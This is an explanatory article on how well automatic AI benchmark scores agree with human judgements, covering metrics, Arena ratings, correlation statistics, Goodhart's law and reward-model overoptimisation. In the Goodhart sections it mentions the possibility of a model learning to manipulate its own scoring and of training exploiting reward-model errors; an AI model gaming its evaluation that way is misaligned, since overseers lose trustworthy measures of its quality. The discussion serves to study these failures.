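# Do AI benchmark scores track human judgement, before and after heavy optimisation?

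## Automatic scores, human judgements and how agreement is measured

An automatic benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which a program, not a person, scores an AI system's outputs. Developers use benchmarks to compare systems, choose between versions of one system and report progress. The scoring rule is called the metric, such as the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice exam or the number of words a machine translation shares with a human one. Because scoring is automatic, a run costs little and other teams can repeat it.

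People who consult an automatic score usually want to know whether a reader or user would find the output good, which the scoring program cannot observe. Researchers test whether a benchmark measures this by collecting automatic scores and human judgements for a group of systems and computing how closely the two match. Machine translation has the longest record of such checks. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) traces them back to 2007 at WMT, the field's yearly conference and competition.

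A check of this kind describes only the systems that existed when researchers ran it. Once a benchmark is successful, developers work to raise their scores on it, which is called optimisation pressure, and the scores may start to rise faster than the quality they are meant to measure. The excess is called score inflation. Detecting it requires knowing what the scoring program counts, what the human judges did, and which statistic compares the two.

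### How programs score outputs

The simplest metric compares a model's answer with an answer key. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, both work this way. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes fixed questions with known answers as the most common form of evaluation for large language models, partly because it is cheap and reproducible. This method doesn't cover requests that have no answer key, such as a request for career advice.

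For computer code, unit tests serve as the answer key. In HumanEval, for example, the model writes a short function from a description, and a program runs the function on prepared inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. The tests cover only the behaviour their author thought to check, and code that passes can still be hard to read or maintain.

Translation and summarisation allow many correct outputs, so the older metrics measure word overlap with a reference, a text that a person wrote for the same input. BLEU (2002) counts the short word sequences that an output shares with the reference and penalises outputs that are too short. A good translation that uses different words therefore scores badly. The method also relies on the reference being good. WMT's annotators score the human reference in the same way as the machine translations, and *REBEAL* (2026) uses their annotations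 from 2022 to 2024 to count the errors in the references. According to its subtitle, human references are no longer the best translation.

Instead of counting matching words, trained metrics use a neural network fitted to past human ratings to predict the rating a new output would receive. One example is Google's MetricX, whose training data come from WMT ratings from 2015 to 2024, according to *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025). Such a metric can give credit for a paraphrase, but it also picks up any habits the raters had.

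The newest kind is the LLM judge, a large language model that follows written instructions to score or compare the outputs of other systems. MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for chatbots, uses GPT-4 as the judge. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes this as a scalable way to approximate human preferences that would otherwise be very expensive to collect. A judge can also return more than a number. In *GEMBA-MQM* (2023), GPT-4 marks the individual errors in a translation.

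### How people judge outputs

Human judgement also comes in several forms, and the choice of form matters. The cheapest is a rating. Between 2015 and 2023, WMT collected "direct assessment" scores from 0 to 100 for nearly 50 language pairs, mostly from non-experts. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) used a comparative scale instead. Annotators saw a conversation with a Llama 2 chat model beside one with GPT-3.5 and marked their preference from 1 to 7. At least three people judged each comparison, and the researchers averaged their marks.

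Error marking takes more work from annotators. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), an annotator highlights each error in a translation and records its type and severity. A formula then adds up penalties, usually five points for a major error and one for a minor one, so a lower total is better. The annotators in *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) were professional translators who do this work regularly, and each segment had three independent annotations. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) calls this kind of expert annotation the standard ground truth for WMT's comparison of metrics. Because it is expensive, it covers only a handful of language pairs. In 2024 WMT introduced a compromise, error span annotation, in which experts mark the errors and their severity, then give an overall score out of 100.

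In a blind pairwise vote, a person judges only which of two unlabelled outputs is better. The best-known collection of such votes is Arena, a public leaderboard that grew out of LMSYS, a project of several universities. It launched in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later became LMArena. By the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), it had gathered over 3 million votes. A visitor types any prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models and clicks one of four buttons: left is better, right is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang and colleagues chose comparison over scoring because they saw no way to get a large crowd of strangers to grade by the same standard.

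Finally, an expert can decide whether to accept a piece of work, as a software maintainer does with a proposed code change. This yes-or-no verdict is slow to obtain, but it covers everything that matters for use, including requirements no test author wrote down.

### From votes to ratings

Pairwise votes do not give a ranking by themselves, because models meet different opponents different numbers of times. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, solves this by assigning each model one strength number, ξ (the Greek letter xi), such that

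P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A))

A program then searches for the strengths under which the recorded votes are most probable. Only differences between strengths count, so the zero point is arbitrary, and Arena converts the numbers to a scale like that of chess ratings. The conversion code, which bryanyzhu (2024), in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system*, reproduces from Arena's own notebook, uses a scale of 400, base 10 and a starting value of 1000. With ratings R in place of strengths the formula becomes

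P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a blog post from December, lists GPT-4-Turbo at 1217 and Claude 2.1 at 1118. With a 99-point lead, GPT-4-Turbo should win 1/(1 + 10^(−99/400)), or about 64%, of its meetings with Claude 2.1, counting a tie as half a win for each. Claude 2.1 should still win about 36%, although the gap looks large on the leaderboard.

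The same post explains why LMSYS replaced Elo, the chess rating system it first used, with Bradley-Terry. Elo updates a rating after every game and gives recent games more weight, which suits players who improve. A fixed version of a language model does not improve, so the order of its games should not matter. Bradley-Terry uses all the games at once, and its ratings were more stable and had better confidence intervals.

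A single rating per model is a simplification, because results vary by topic. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on Python game programming and 53.3% on film recommendations. A single rating combines such results according to how often visitors ask about each topic. LMArena's published ranking code can include other features of a contest in the statistical model, which is how the site produces leaderboards that adjust for the style of an answer.

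### Measuring agreement

Researchers often use four statistics to compare a benchmark's scores with those a panel of people gave the same systems.

Pearson's correlation, r, divides the covariance of the two lists by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to +1 and shows how closely the points lie to a straight line, so the sizes of the gaps between systems affect it. Spearman's correlation, ρ, is Pearson's formula applied to ranks. Without ties it reduces to

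ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a system's two ranks and n the number of systems. Kendall's correlation, τ, goes through every pair of systems, subtracts the number of pairs in opposite orders from the number in the same order, and divides by the total. Pairwise agreement, which translation researchers call pairwise accuracy, is the share of pairs in the same order. As Thompson and colleagues point out, it carries the same information as Kendall's coefficient, since τ = 2 × agreement − 1. A benchmark that ordered each pair by a coin toss would average 50% agreement and a τ of zero.

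Take six systems:

| System | Benchmark rank | Human rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| F | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − 24/210, or 0.89. Six systems make 15 pairs, and the benchmark and the people put two of them, A–B and E–F, in opposite orders. Such pairs are called rank inversions. Pairwise agreement is therefore 13 out of 15 (87%), and Kendall's τ is (13 − 2)/15, or 0.73. Because the same data yield 0.89, 0.87 or 0.73 depending on the statistic, figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same one. All three values look fairly high, but the benchmark ranks the wrong system first, and a buyer choosing a single system would care only about that mistake.

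Two rankings of only a few systems can also agree by chance. Six systems can be ordered in 720 ways, and 20 of those orderings have two inversions or fewer, so chance alone would produce agreement this good about 3% of the time. With four systems, chance would produce a perfect match once in 24 times. Schaeffer and colleagues collected judgements on more than 13,000 dialogues from 2,104 annotators, but they studied only four models, so each of their correlations compares one list of four averages with another.

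WMT has changed its choice of statistic repeatedly. It used Spearman from 2007 to 2013, then moved to Pearson, because swapping two nearly equal systems lowers Spearman as much as swapping two very different ones. However, one very bad system can dominate Pearson. For example, if five systems have metric scores of 30, 31, 32, 33 and 34 and human scores of 71, 70, 72, 70 and 71, the correlation is exactly zero. Adding a sixth system with a metric score of 10 and a human score of 40 raises r to 0.99, though the metric is no better at telling the first five apart. Conversely, the correlation can fall when only similar systems remain in the comparison, which is called range restriction. WMT adopted pairwise agreement in 2021 partly because Pearson is sensitive to outliers.

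Pairwise agreement has weaknesses too. When two systems are equally good, a metric can match the human order by luck, so *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021), which proposed the statistic for comparing translation metrics, also computes it without the pairs that human judges could not reliably separate. The statistic is also coarse, and Thompson and colleagues found that it gave the 21 metrics in WMT's 2022 English–German comparison only 11 distinct scores. They proposed soft pairwise accuracy, which compares degrees of confidence. For each pair of systems, a permutation test gives one p-value from the human scores and another from the metric's. The p-value is near 0 if the first system is clearly better, near 1 if the second is, and 0.5 if nothing separates them. The metric's score for the pair is 1 minus the absolute difference between the two p-values. If human judges are nearly certain that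 the first system is better (0.01) and the metric only slightly favours it (0.40), the metric scores 0.61, whereas pairwise agreement would count the pair as fully correct. WMT made soft pairwise accuracy its official system-level measure in 2024.

All the examples so far concern system-level correlation, in which each list contains one average score per system. Item-level agreement (segment-level, in translation) measures how well a metric distinguishes better individual outputs from worse ones. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (2026) illustrates a common procedure, which is to compute Kendall's τ across the available translations of each source segment, then average over segments. Which metric is best can depend on the level. According to the summary in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), metrics built on large language models came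 first at the system level at WMT in 2025 but did worse than simpler similarity measures at the segment level.

Averaging explains much of the difference. Random errors on single outputs cancel over a thousand sentences, so a metric that is unreliable on any one sentence can still rank systems well. Averaging does not remove a constant bias. If a metric favours long answers and one system always writes them, more data will only make the mistake look more certain. A good system-level correlation supports using a metric to compare systems, but it is little evidence that the metric can pick the best of ten drafts. Training a model against a metric depends on that same item-by-item judgement.

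### Why human judgement is an imperfect yardstick

Raters disagree with each other. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students re-judge Arena contests between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models, blind and with instructions to check facts against outside sources. Two students chose the same answer in 89.8% of the contests against one weaker model and 79.4% against the other. Most of their disagreements were over prompts with no single right answer, where either response was defensible. A metric cannot be expected to agree perfectly with judgements like these, and *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) recommends that organisers publish an estimate of the highest attainable agreement beside the scores.

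Human scores can also depend on the method used to collect them. *IndicQE-APE* (2026), a collection of translation data for Indian languages, includes 2,327 segments with both a direct rating and an MQM score. The two correlate at 0.57 (Pearson) and 0.37 (Kendall). These figures are a poor guide to human consistency in general, because the segments come from a single batch with a narrow spread of quality, which lowers the correlations.

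Non-experts also miss errors. Arena voters matched the experts' choice in 73% to 83% of the contests, somewhat less often than the experts matched each other's. Chiang and colleagues attributed the gap mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked false statements. The experts spent three to five minutes on each comparison. The voters still picked the right winner overall but understated its lead. GPT-4-Turbo won 76.3% of the sampled contests with GPT-3.5 by the voters' count and 82.5% or 89.4% by the experts'. Professionals miss errors too. When locating errors in translations, human annotators at WMT in 2025 scored 47% on F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of marks that are correct. The best automatic systems scored 9% to 13%.

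Even a careful vote records preference rather than capability. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues name "human satisfaction" as the ultimate metric in *Chatbot Arena*, the poster version of their work. A pleasant, confident answer can satisfy a reader who can't check it. A model may also be able to solve problems that few visitors pose.

Lastly, people's standards change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against a mean of 17.1% over the whole period. Individual voters cast such votes more often over time, and later arrivals cast them more often than earlier ones. The stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. The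 data labelled the prompts' language and difficulty but omitted their text, so harder requests may account for part of the rise in "both are bad" votes. Even so, the contrast between that rise and the stable preference for the stronger model is a reason to trust side-by-side comparisons more than absolute ratings from different years.

### How a developer can raise a score

A higher score can come about in at least six ways, which affect quality differently.

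| Route | What the developer does | What happens to quality |
|---|---|---|
| Better general ability | Trains a more capable model | Rises, on the benchmark and elsewhere |
| Training on similar tasks | Adds practice material of the benchmark's type | Rises on tasks of that type; may stay flat on others |
| Training on the metric | Makes the metric itself the training target | Rises while metric and people agree; can then stall or fall |
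| Picking outputs | Generates many outputs and keeps the top scorer | The model stays the same; the chosen output is better only if the metric is right about single items |
| Picking model versions | Tests many versions and publishes the best result | Rises by less than the score; unchanged if the versions were equally good |
| Contamination | Trains on test items or close copies, knowingly or not | Unchanged: the model recalls answers |

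Contamination is the clearest case of a score rising without the model improving. Publishing only the highest-rated of several versions can have the same effect without any leaked data. Suppose a developer submits ten equally good versions of a model, and each measured rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest rating will be about 15 points above the true value on average, and that gain is entirely luck. If the versions differ in quality, picking the highest-rated one brings some real improvement, but luck still raises its rating.

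Training on the metric and picking outputs are harder to classify, because the outcome depends on the metric. Both often use a reward model, which developers train to predict human preference, as the target. If the reward model is accurate for those outputs, people will like the results better, but if it overrates a feature such as length, both methods will produce more of that feature. Someone has to look at the outputs again to tell which has happened, because neither the score nor the developer's intention shows it.

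Routes also mix in practice. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy page as of April 2026, allows every developer to test several unreleased variants of a model, within the site's capacity, and states that the site shares conversation data from these tests to help developers improve their models. Developers can therefore pick the variant that scores best, and they can also train on data that closely resembles the test, which may well make their models better at the kind of request that Arena's visitors send. Under the policy, the score of a model tested this way is marked as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after its public release. Those votes should dilute the part of the chosen variant's score that is due to luck, but they don't remove anything the model has learned about voters' tastes.

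## Why the correlation should fall, and when it should not

Most ways to raise a score can add points that do not reflect quality. Whether they weaken the correlation with human judgement depends mainly on how unevenly they are spread across systems, as a short calculation shows.

### A score in three parts

Suppose that a system's benchmark score S is the sum of three parts:

S = Q + E + G

Q is the system's quality. E is random error, such as luck in which questions the benchmark happens to include. G is benchmark-specific gain, meaning the points a developer earns by working on this benchmark without making the system any better. Assume for now that the three parts vary independently. The covariance of S and Q is then just the variance of Q, and the variance of S is the sum of the three variances. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations (SD) gives the correlation:

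r = SD(Q) / √(Var(Q) + Var(E) + Var(G))

If the SD of quality is 1 and the SD of error is 0.48, the correlation on a new benchmark that nobody has optimised for is 1/√(1 + 0.23), or 0.90. Developers then start working on the benchmark, some much harder than others, so their gains vary with an SD of 1. The correlation drops to 1/√(1 + 0.23 + 1), or 0.67. If quality, error and gain are all normally distributed, the share of pairs that the benchmark puts in the wrong order rises from 14% to 27%.

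Suppose every developer gains the same amount. The variance of G is then zero, so the correlation stays at 0.90 and the ranking does not change, although every score is too high. A buyer can still choose between systems as well as before, but someone who reads the rising scores as progress is misled, and checking the correlation again would not reveal the mistake.

These results also depend on the assumption that gain is independent of quality. Developers of the best models may have more staff and computing power to spend on benchmarks, in which case gain and quality rise together. If the two correlate at 0.5, the score's correlation with quality is 0.83 instead of 0.67. If gain rises exactly in step with quality, the score's correlation with quality reaches 0.97, higher than before anyone optimised, because the gain widens the gaps between systems while the random error stays the same size.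 Developers of weaker models may instead work harder on the benchmark to catch up. If gain and quality correlate at −0.5, the score's correlation with quality falls to 0.45.

Researchers never observe Q itself, only people's ratings of it. If the errors in those ratings are independent of the benchmark's, the correlation between benchmark and ratings is the product of each one's correlation with quality. For example, if the ratings correlate with quality at 0.95 and the benchmark at 0.90, they correlate with each other at 0.86. The problem is worse if G also raises human ratings, as a confident tone might. Suppose that people reward G exactly as the benchmark does and make no other errors. The benchmark and the ratings then correlate at 0.95, although the benchmark correlates with quality at only 0.67 and the ratings at 0.71.

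### When only similar systems remain

The correlation can also fall when no developer has gamed anything. Range restriction is an old problem in psychology, where researchers want to know how well an entrance test predicts success but can observe success only among the people admitted. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give the standard formula, due to Thorndike, for estimating the correlation among all applicants from the correlation among those admitted. Turned round, it predicts the correlation r′ that remains after the selection:

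r′ = ur / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

Here r is the correlation in the full group, and u is the SD of the scores in the selected group divided by their SD in the full group. With r = 0.90 and u = 0.25, r′ is 0.225/√0.24, or 0.46. If the scores on a leaderboard are evenly spread, keeping the top quarter of the systems gives a u of exactly 0.25. Selection removes most of the differences in quality that the score could detect but leaves the random error unchanged.

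The psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance examination by how well it ranks the people it admitted (quoted in Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe, 2017, *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test for the effect of indirect range restriction*). Similarly, a benchmark that ranks the ten best models badly may still separate strong models from weak ones. Range restriction also makes studies hard to compare, because it creates artificial variation between correlations (*Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*). Two sound studies of one benchmark can therefore disagree merely because one included weaker systems.

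Thorndike's formula covers selection on the score alone. People who compare AI systems often choose which ones to include partly by something else, such as price or results on another test. Zimmermann and colleagues simulated this kind of selection with 1,000 medical school applicants, ranked by the sum of a test score and an unrelated school grade. The test correlated with later success at 0.57 among all applicants and at 0.37 among the top fifth. Within that fifth, test scores and grades correlated at −0.71, because applicants who were weak on one had to be strong on the other to rank that high. Over repeated simulations, Thorndike's formula gave estimates of the correlation among all applicants that were about 0.10 too low.

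To separate restriction from gaming, researchers need automatic scores and human ratings, each on a constant scale, for both older and newer systems. They can then fit a straight line that predicts quality from score. Zimmermann and colleagues explain that the correction assumes selection changes neither the slope of this line nor the scatter around it. A gain that varies between developers changes both. The table applies the three-part model, with all amounts in SDs of quality.

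| Situation | Correlation | Slope | Scatter (SD) | Quality at a given score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New benchmark, no gain | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.43 | Baseline |
| Equal gain of 1 for everyone | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.43 | Lower by 0.81 |
| Gain varies with an SD of 1 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.74 | Lower among high scorers |
| No gain, top scorers only (u = 0.25) | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.43 | Same as baseline |

The simplest check is to have the same people rate some weaker, older systems alongside the new ones. If the narrow range of quality alone caused the fall, the correlation across all the systems should return to about 0.90, and the same line should fit old and new systems. If developers gamed the benchmark, people should rate the new systems lower than the line for the old systems predicts. Testing the systems on fresh items gives separate evidence, because gains that depend on the old items should disappear,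 while a narrow spread of quality would remain.

The slope in the table falls even without gaming if systems are close together because they have all become about equally good, and not because someone picked the top scorers. The researchers should then fit the line the other way, predicting score from quality. Convergence leaves the scatter around that line at 0.48, whereas a varying gain raises it to 1.11. Benchmark drift can also widen the scatter, when new systems write in ways the scoring program handles badly. Wider scatter can therefore be evidence that scores have become less reliable, but not that anyone targeted them.

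### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The idea that optimising a measure spoils it is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. He wrote in 1975 that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for purposes of control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither version explains how the collapse happens, but Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four mechanisms, which often occur together.

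Regressional Goodhart requires only random error. A buyer who picks the top model on a leaderboard is also selecting for lucky errors, as with the ten equally good versions described earlier, so the model's quality is predictably lower than its score suggests. In the three-part model without gain, a system that scores 2 points above average has an expected quality of 1.63. Manheim and Garrabrant regard the effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also the easiest form of Goodhart to correct, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out, because Bayes' rule shows how far to mark the score down. Choosing the model with the higher score is still the right decision here.

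In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes systems into a range where the old relationship between score and quality no longer holds. The metric may have been an approximation that worked only for ordinary outputs, or different rules may apply at the extreme. *Embedded Agency* likens extremal Goodhart to extrapolation and regressional Goodhart to interpolation, and considers extremal failures harder to anticipate. One example is SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real software problems and runs the project's own tests on the result. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, recount how OpenAI audited 138 of its problems that a strong model had not solved consistently. The auditors found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. A higher score meant more skill while models were still failing sound problems.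 With leading scores near 80%, much of the remaining room for improvement lay in flawed problems, where a model could gain points by guessing what the tests required. The audit shows only that this benchmark had stopped measuring skill well near the top, though Landgrebe and Smith use such cases to argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on the measure, or on something connected with it, in a way that breaks the measure's link to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a teacher who trains pupils in test-taking technique. Scores on two different tests rise and the correlation between them probably falls, though the pupils are not necessarily worse off. For AI systems, the usual example is a reward model that overrates length. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains that a reward model may learn to do this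 because informative answers tend to be both longer and better, although making an answer longer does not improve it. LLM judges also tend to favour longer answers. The most direct intervention changes only the measure, as when a teacher alters the grades. Contamination does this. OpenAI's auditors found that leading models from several developers could reproduce some of SWE-bench Verified's reference solutions.

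In adversarial Goodhart, a second party with its own aims knows which measure will decide the outcome. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported that some developers tested many private variants of a model on Arena and published only the best. This produces lucky errors on purpose, and Bayes' rule is much harder to apply because readers of the leaderboard do not know how many variants were tested. The second party could also be the model, if it learns to manipulate its own scoring. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not cover this possibility because its models were too weak for such strategies, and it cautioned against extending its results to more capable models.

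The four forms explain why a score failed and suggest different remedies, but they do not predict how large the failure will be. Its size depends heavily on the distribution of the metric's errors.

### When extreme errors decide the result

With normally distributed error, harder selection still finds better systems. This may stop being true when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. A power law is heavy-tailed, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

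El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also model the score as quality plus independent error, which gives the same formula for the correlation. They then calculate the correlation between score and quality within only the top-scoring share of candidates. They call it weak Goodhart when this correlation falls to about zero, so that further selection is useless, and strong Goodhart when it becomes negative, so that further selection does harm.

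When both parts are normal, the correlation falls toward zero very slowly. If a benchmark's correlation starts at 0.90, it falls to 0.65 among the top 10% of candidates, 0.54 among the top 1% and 0.48 among the top 0.1%. This is range restriction again, and it doesn't harm the choice, because the average quality of the three groups keeps rising, from 1.6 to 2.4 to 3.0 SDs above the mean.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang then consider a quality with a maximum value and vary the distribution of the error. With exponential error, the average quality of the selected candidates rises with the threshold at first and then stays level, because once the threshold exceeds the maximum quality, raising it further eliminates good and bad candidates in equal proportion. With power-law error, average quality rises and then falls back to the average before selection, because at a very high threshold every candidate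 needs an enormous error to pass, and being good hardly improves the odds. In one of their examples, this fall occurred even though the SD of the error was only 1/256 of the SD of quality and the overall correlation was above 0.9999.

From such results they derive a limit on how selective one can safely be, but it is far too strict as a general rule. At a correlation of 0.9, they say, a developer should keep roughly the top half of the candidates, and choosing the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. Normally distributed errors do not cause the problem at all. When quality also follows a power law, the harm may not begin until selection is much stricter, and if the tail of quality is sufficiently heavier than that of the error, the correlation among top candidates approaches 1.

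Training a model against a metric raises a similar problem. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model against a reward model, usually with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities the two models give to each output, and is meant to keep outputs in the range where the reward model is reliable. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty cannot guarantee this if the reward is heavy-tailed. However high an average reward and however small a KL divergence one chooses, some model achieves both. If true quality is light-tailed, that model may be no better than the starting model.

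The proof relies on very rare outputs with very large errors. Suppose a model behaves like the starting model in 9,999 cases out of 10,000, and in the remaining case gives an answer that the reward model overrates by a million points. The average reward rises by 100 points. If the probability of an error above size t falls as 1/t³, the starting model would make an error this large with probability 10⁻¹⁸, and the KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.003. If the errors were normal with an SD of 1, the same change would require a divergence of about 50 million.

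Conversely, Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and quality are both light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, then loosening the penalty raises quality without limit. They find that the outcome also depends on the tails when a developer keeps only outputs that score above a threshold. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than quality's, the average quality of the kept outputs falls back to the average for all outputs as the threshold rises. If the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential, the average quality of the kept outputs increases without limit.

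The favourable results require the error to be independent of quality, not just to average zero at every level of quality. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, quality is normal with an SD of 1. The metric makes normal errors with an SD of 2 for outputs within one SD of average quality, and no errors for the rest. Every error is light-tailed and unbiased, but a very high score is far more likely to come from a mediocre output with a large error than from an excellent output. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the outputs above it falls back to zero.

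El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when a score's error depends on true quality, selecting for higher scores can reduce quality. In their example, the error has zero mean and the same variance at every level of quality, but its tail is heaviest where quality is lowest. As the selected score rises, expected quality therefore falls without limit. They also simulated a recommendation system whose test underestimated how strongly past recommendations shape a user's tastes. Across the settings they tried, the test score had a correlation of 0.8 with true user satisfaction, but the setting with the best test score achieved a satisfaction of only 986, when 56,539 was possible. They do not treat this small simulation as strong evidence about real systems. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) has since proposed a formalisation that does not assume error and quality are independent.

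There is little evidence so far on how often real metrics have heavy-tailed errors, but it is mildly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous result on random text. They also searched for unusually high-scoring text and found only modest rewards, for strings that the starting model would almost never write. A model that produced the best of these strings 1% of the time would raise its average reward by a few hundredths of a point, at a KL divergence of about 13 from the starting model. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, and the rewards are only indirect evidence about the errors.

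If those errors are light-tailed, something else must explain why quality fell in experiments that optimised reward models hard. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality, meaning that a reward model may overrate features that people dislike. A benchmark that reports the percentage of correct answers cannot have a heavy-tailed error, because its scores stop at 100. It is still open to contamination and flawed tests, and for these, too, the relationship that matters is the one between score and quality among the highest scorers, about which an overall correlation provides little evidence.

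### A model of benchmarks wearing out

All the calculations so far treat the benchmark's random error as fixed. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, let it grow over time in a model of "benchmark signal depreciation". In the notation used above, their score is

S = Q + G + E/B

where B is the benchmark's validity at a given time. Validity is a weighted sum over the test items. An item contributes most when its difficulty is close to the ability of the leading models, and it contributes less the more it has leaked into training data or become a target for developers. The authors conclude that a fixed benchmark becomes noisier as its validity falls, and that its useful signal moves to the hardest items. They also conclude that replacement items become more expensive, that private producers invest too little in them, and that firms have an incentive to influence which items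 a benchmark includes.

The conclusion about noise follows from how the model defines validity. B divides the error, so a smaller B means a larger error. If B halves, the error SD in the earlier example rises from 0.48 to 0.96 and the correlation falls from 0.90 to 0.72 without any gain. The correlation falls less if the random error comes entirely from luck with individual items, and half the items stop distinguishing between systems because every model now solves them. Relative to the remaining differences between systems, the error then grows by a factor of √2, not 2, and the correlation falls only to 0.83. Esposito and Zhang provide no data to decide between these two assumptions.

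Esposito and Zhang's definition does not imply that validity always declines. An item that is too hard for every model is as uninformative as one that is too easy. A very difficult new benchmark should therefore become more informative as models begin to solve some of it, and lose validity only after they pass most of its items. But when Esposito and Zhang later describe how validity changes from one period to the next, they assume that the rate of loss rises with the ability of the leading models, which excludes that early improvement. Their advice to keep live test items secret while publishing the procedures behind them also depends on assumptions, namely that secrecy reduces exposure and that openness about procedures improves accountability.

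The paper's data concern the cost of writing hard items. On micro1, a platform that hires professionals to train and evaluate AI systems, the pay premium was about 28 percentage points higher for tasks in the top quarter of difficulty than for those in the bottom quarter, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience. This fits the assumption that the expertise needed for hard items is scarce. The paper has no repeated human ratings of new systems on the same fixed test, which would be needed to estimate how fast a benchmark loses validity.

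## How well new benchmarks agree with human judges

Many benchmarks were never checked against human judgement when they were new, so nobody can tell how far their agreement with people has fallen since. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025), a review of 56 medical benchmarks for language models, found only one with any empirical analysis of how its scores relate to clinical performance, and that analysis was preliminary. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found widespread weaknesses that cast doubt on whether they measure the intended abilities. By contrast, the papers that introduced BLEU and GenEval, a benchmark for image generators, compared scores with human ratings, and designers of chat benchmarks have been able to compare their results with Arena's public human ranking since it opened in 2023.

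### Academic tests and chat preferences

Schaeffer and colleagues asked whether conventional benchmarks predict which chat models people prefer. They ran the four Llama 2 chat models (7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters) on 160 benchmarks, counting each MMLU subject and similar subset separately. Paid annotators compared the same models with GPT-3.5 on 11,291 single-turn and 2,081 multi-turn samples. The requests ranged from minestrone recipes to computer code. The researchers sorted the human ratings into 55 areas, categories and subcategories, then correlated each one with each benchmark.

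Most of the correlations were strongly positive. HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and the MMLU questions on nutrition and sociology were among the benchmarks that matched human ratings best. OpenBookQA and COPA, two other reasoning tests, were among the worst. Human ratings for language assistance, such as making a sentence friendlier, and for open question answering had no correlation with most benchmarks. The result for open question answering surprised the researchers because several of the 160 benchmarks test that skill. Most correlations were negative for safety and for adversarial prompts, which probed for dishonest or harmful answers, so models with higher benchmark scores tended to receive worse human ratings. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may break safety rules more easily, or that the safety benchmarks may be poor.

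However, the study compares only four models, and two random rankings of four models match perfectly one time in 24. Across 8,800 pairings of a benchmark with a human category, chance alone would produce about 370 perfect matches and as many perfect reversals. Pearson's correlation is no more reliable with so few models. If the scores were unrelated and normally distributed, every value between −1 and +1 would be equally likely, so one correlation in ten would exceed 0.8.

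Chance does not explain why most of the 8,800 correlations are positive, but they are not independent evidence, because they all come from the same four models, which differ mainly in size. If larger models do better on most benchmarks and people also prefer their answers, nearly every benchmark will correlate with nearly every category of human judgement, even when the two have little to do with each other. The models' parameter counts might correlate with human judgement equally well.

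The same limit affects two further analyses in the paper. Schaeffer and colleagues broke their table of correlations down mathematically and found three underlying dimensions, which they interpret as a general ability factor and two subtler ones. However, each benchmark's scores for the four models, measured from their average, can vary in only three independent ways, so the table could not have had more than three dimensions whatever the benchmarks measured. The researchers also predicted human ratings from about 150 benchmark scores, each time fitting a linear formula to three models and testing it on the fourth. The predictions were mostly close, but they warn against reading much into them with so few models. Testing whether the benchmarks add anything would require comparing these predictions with predictions from model size alone.

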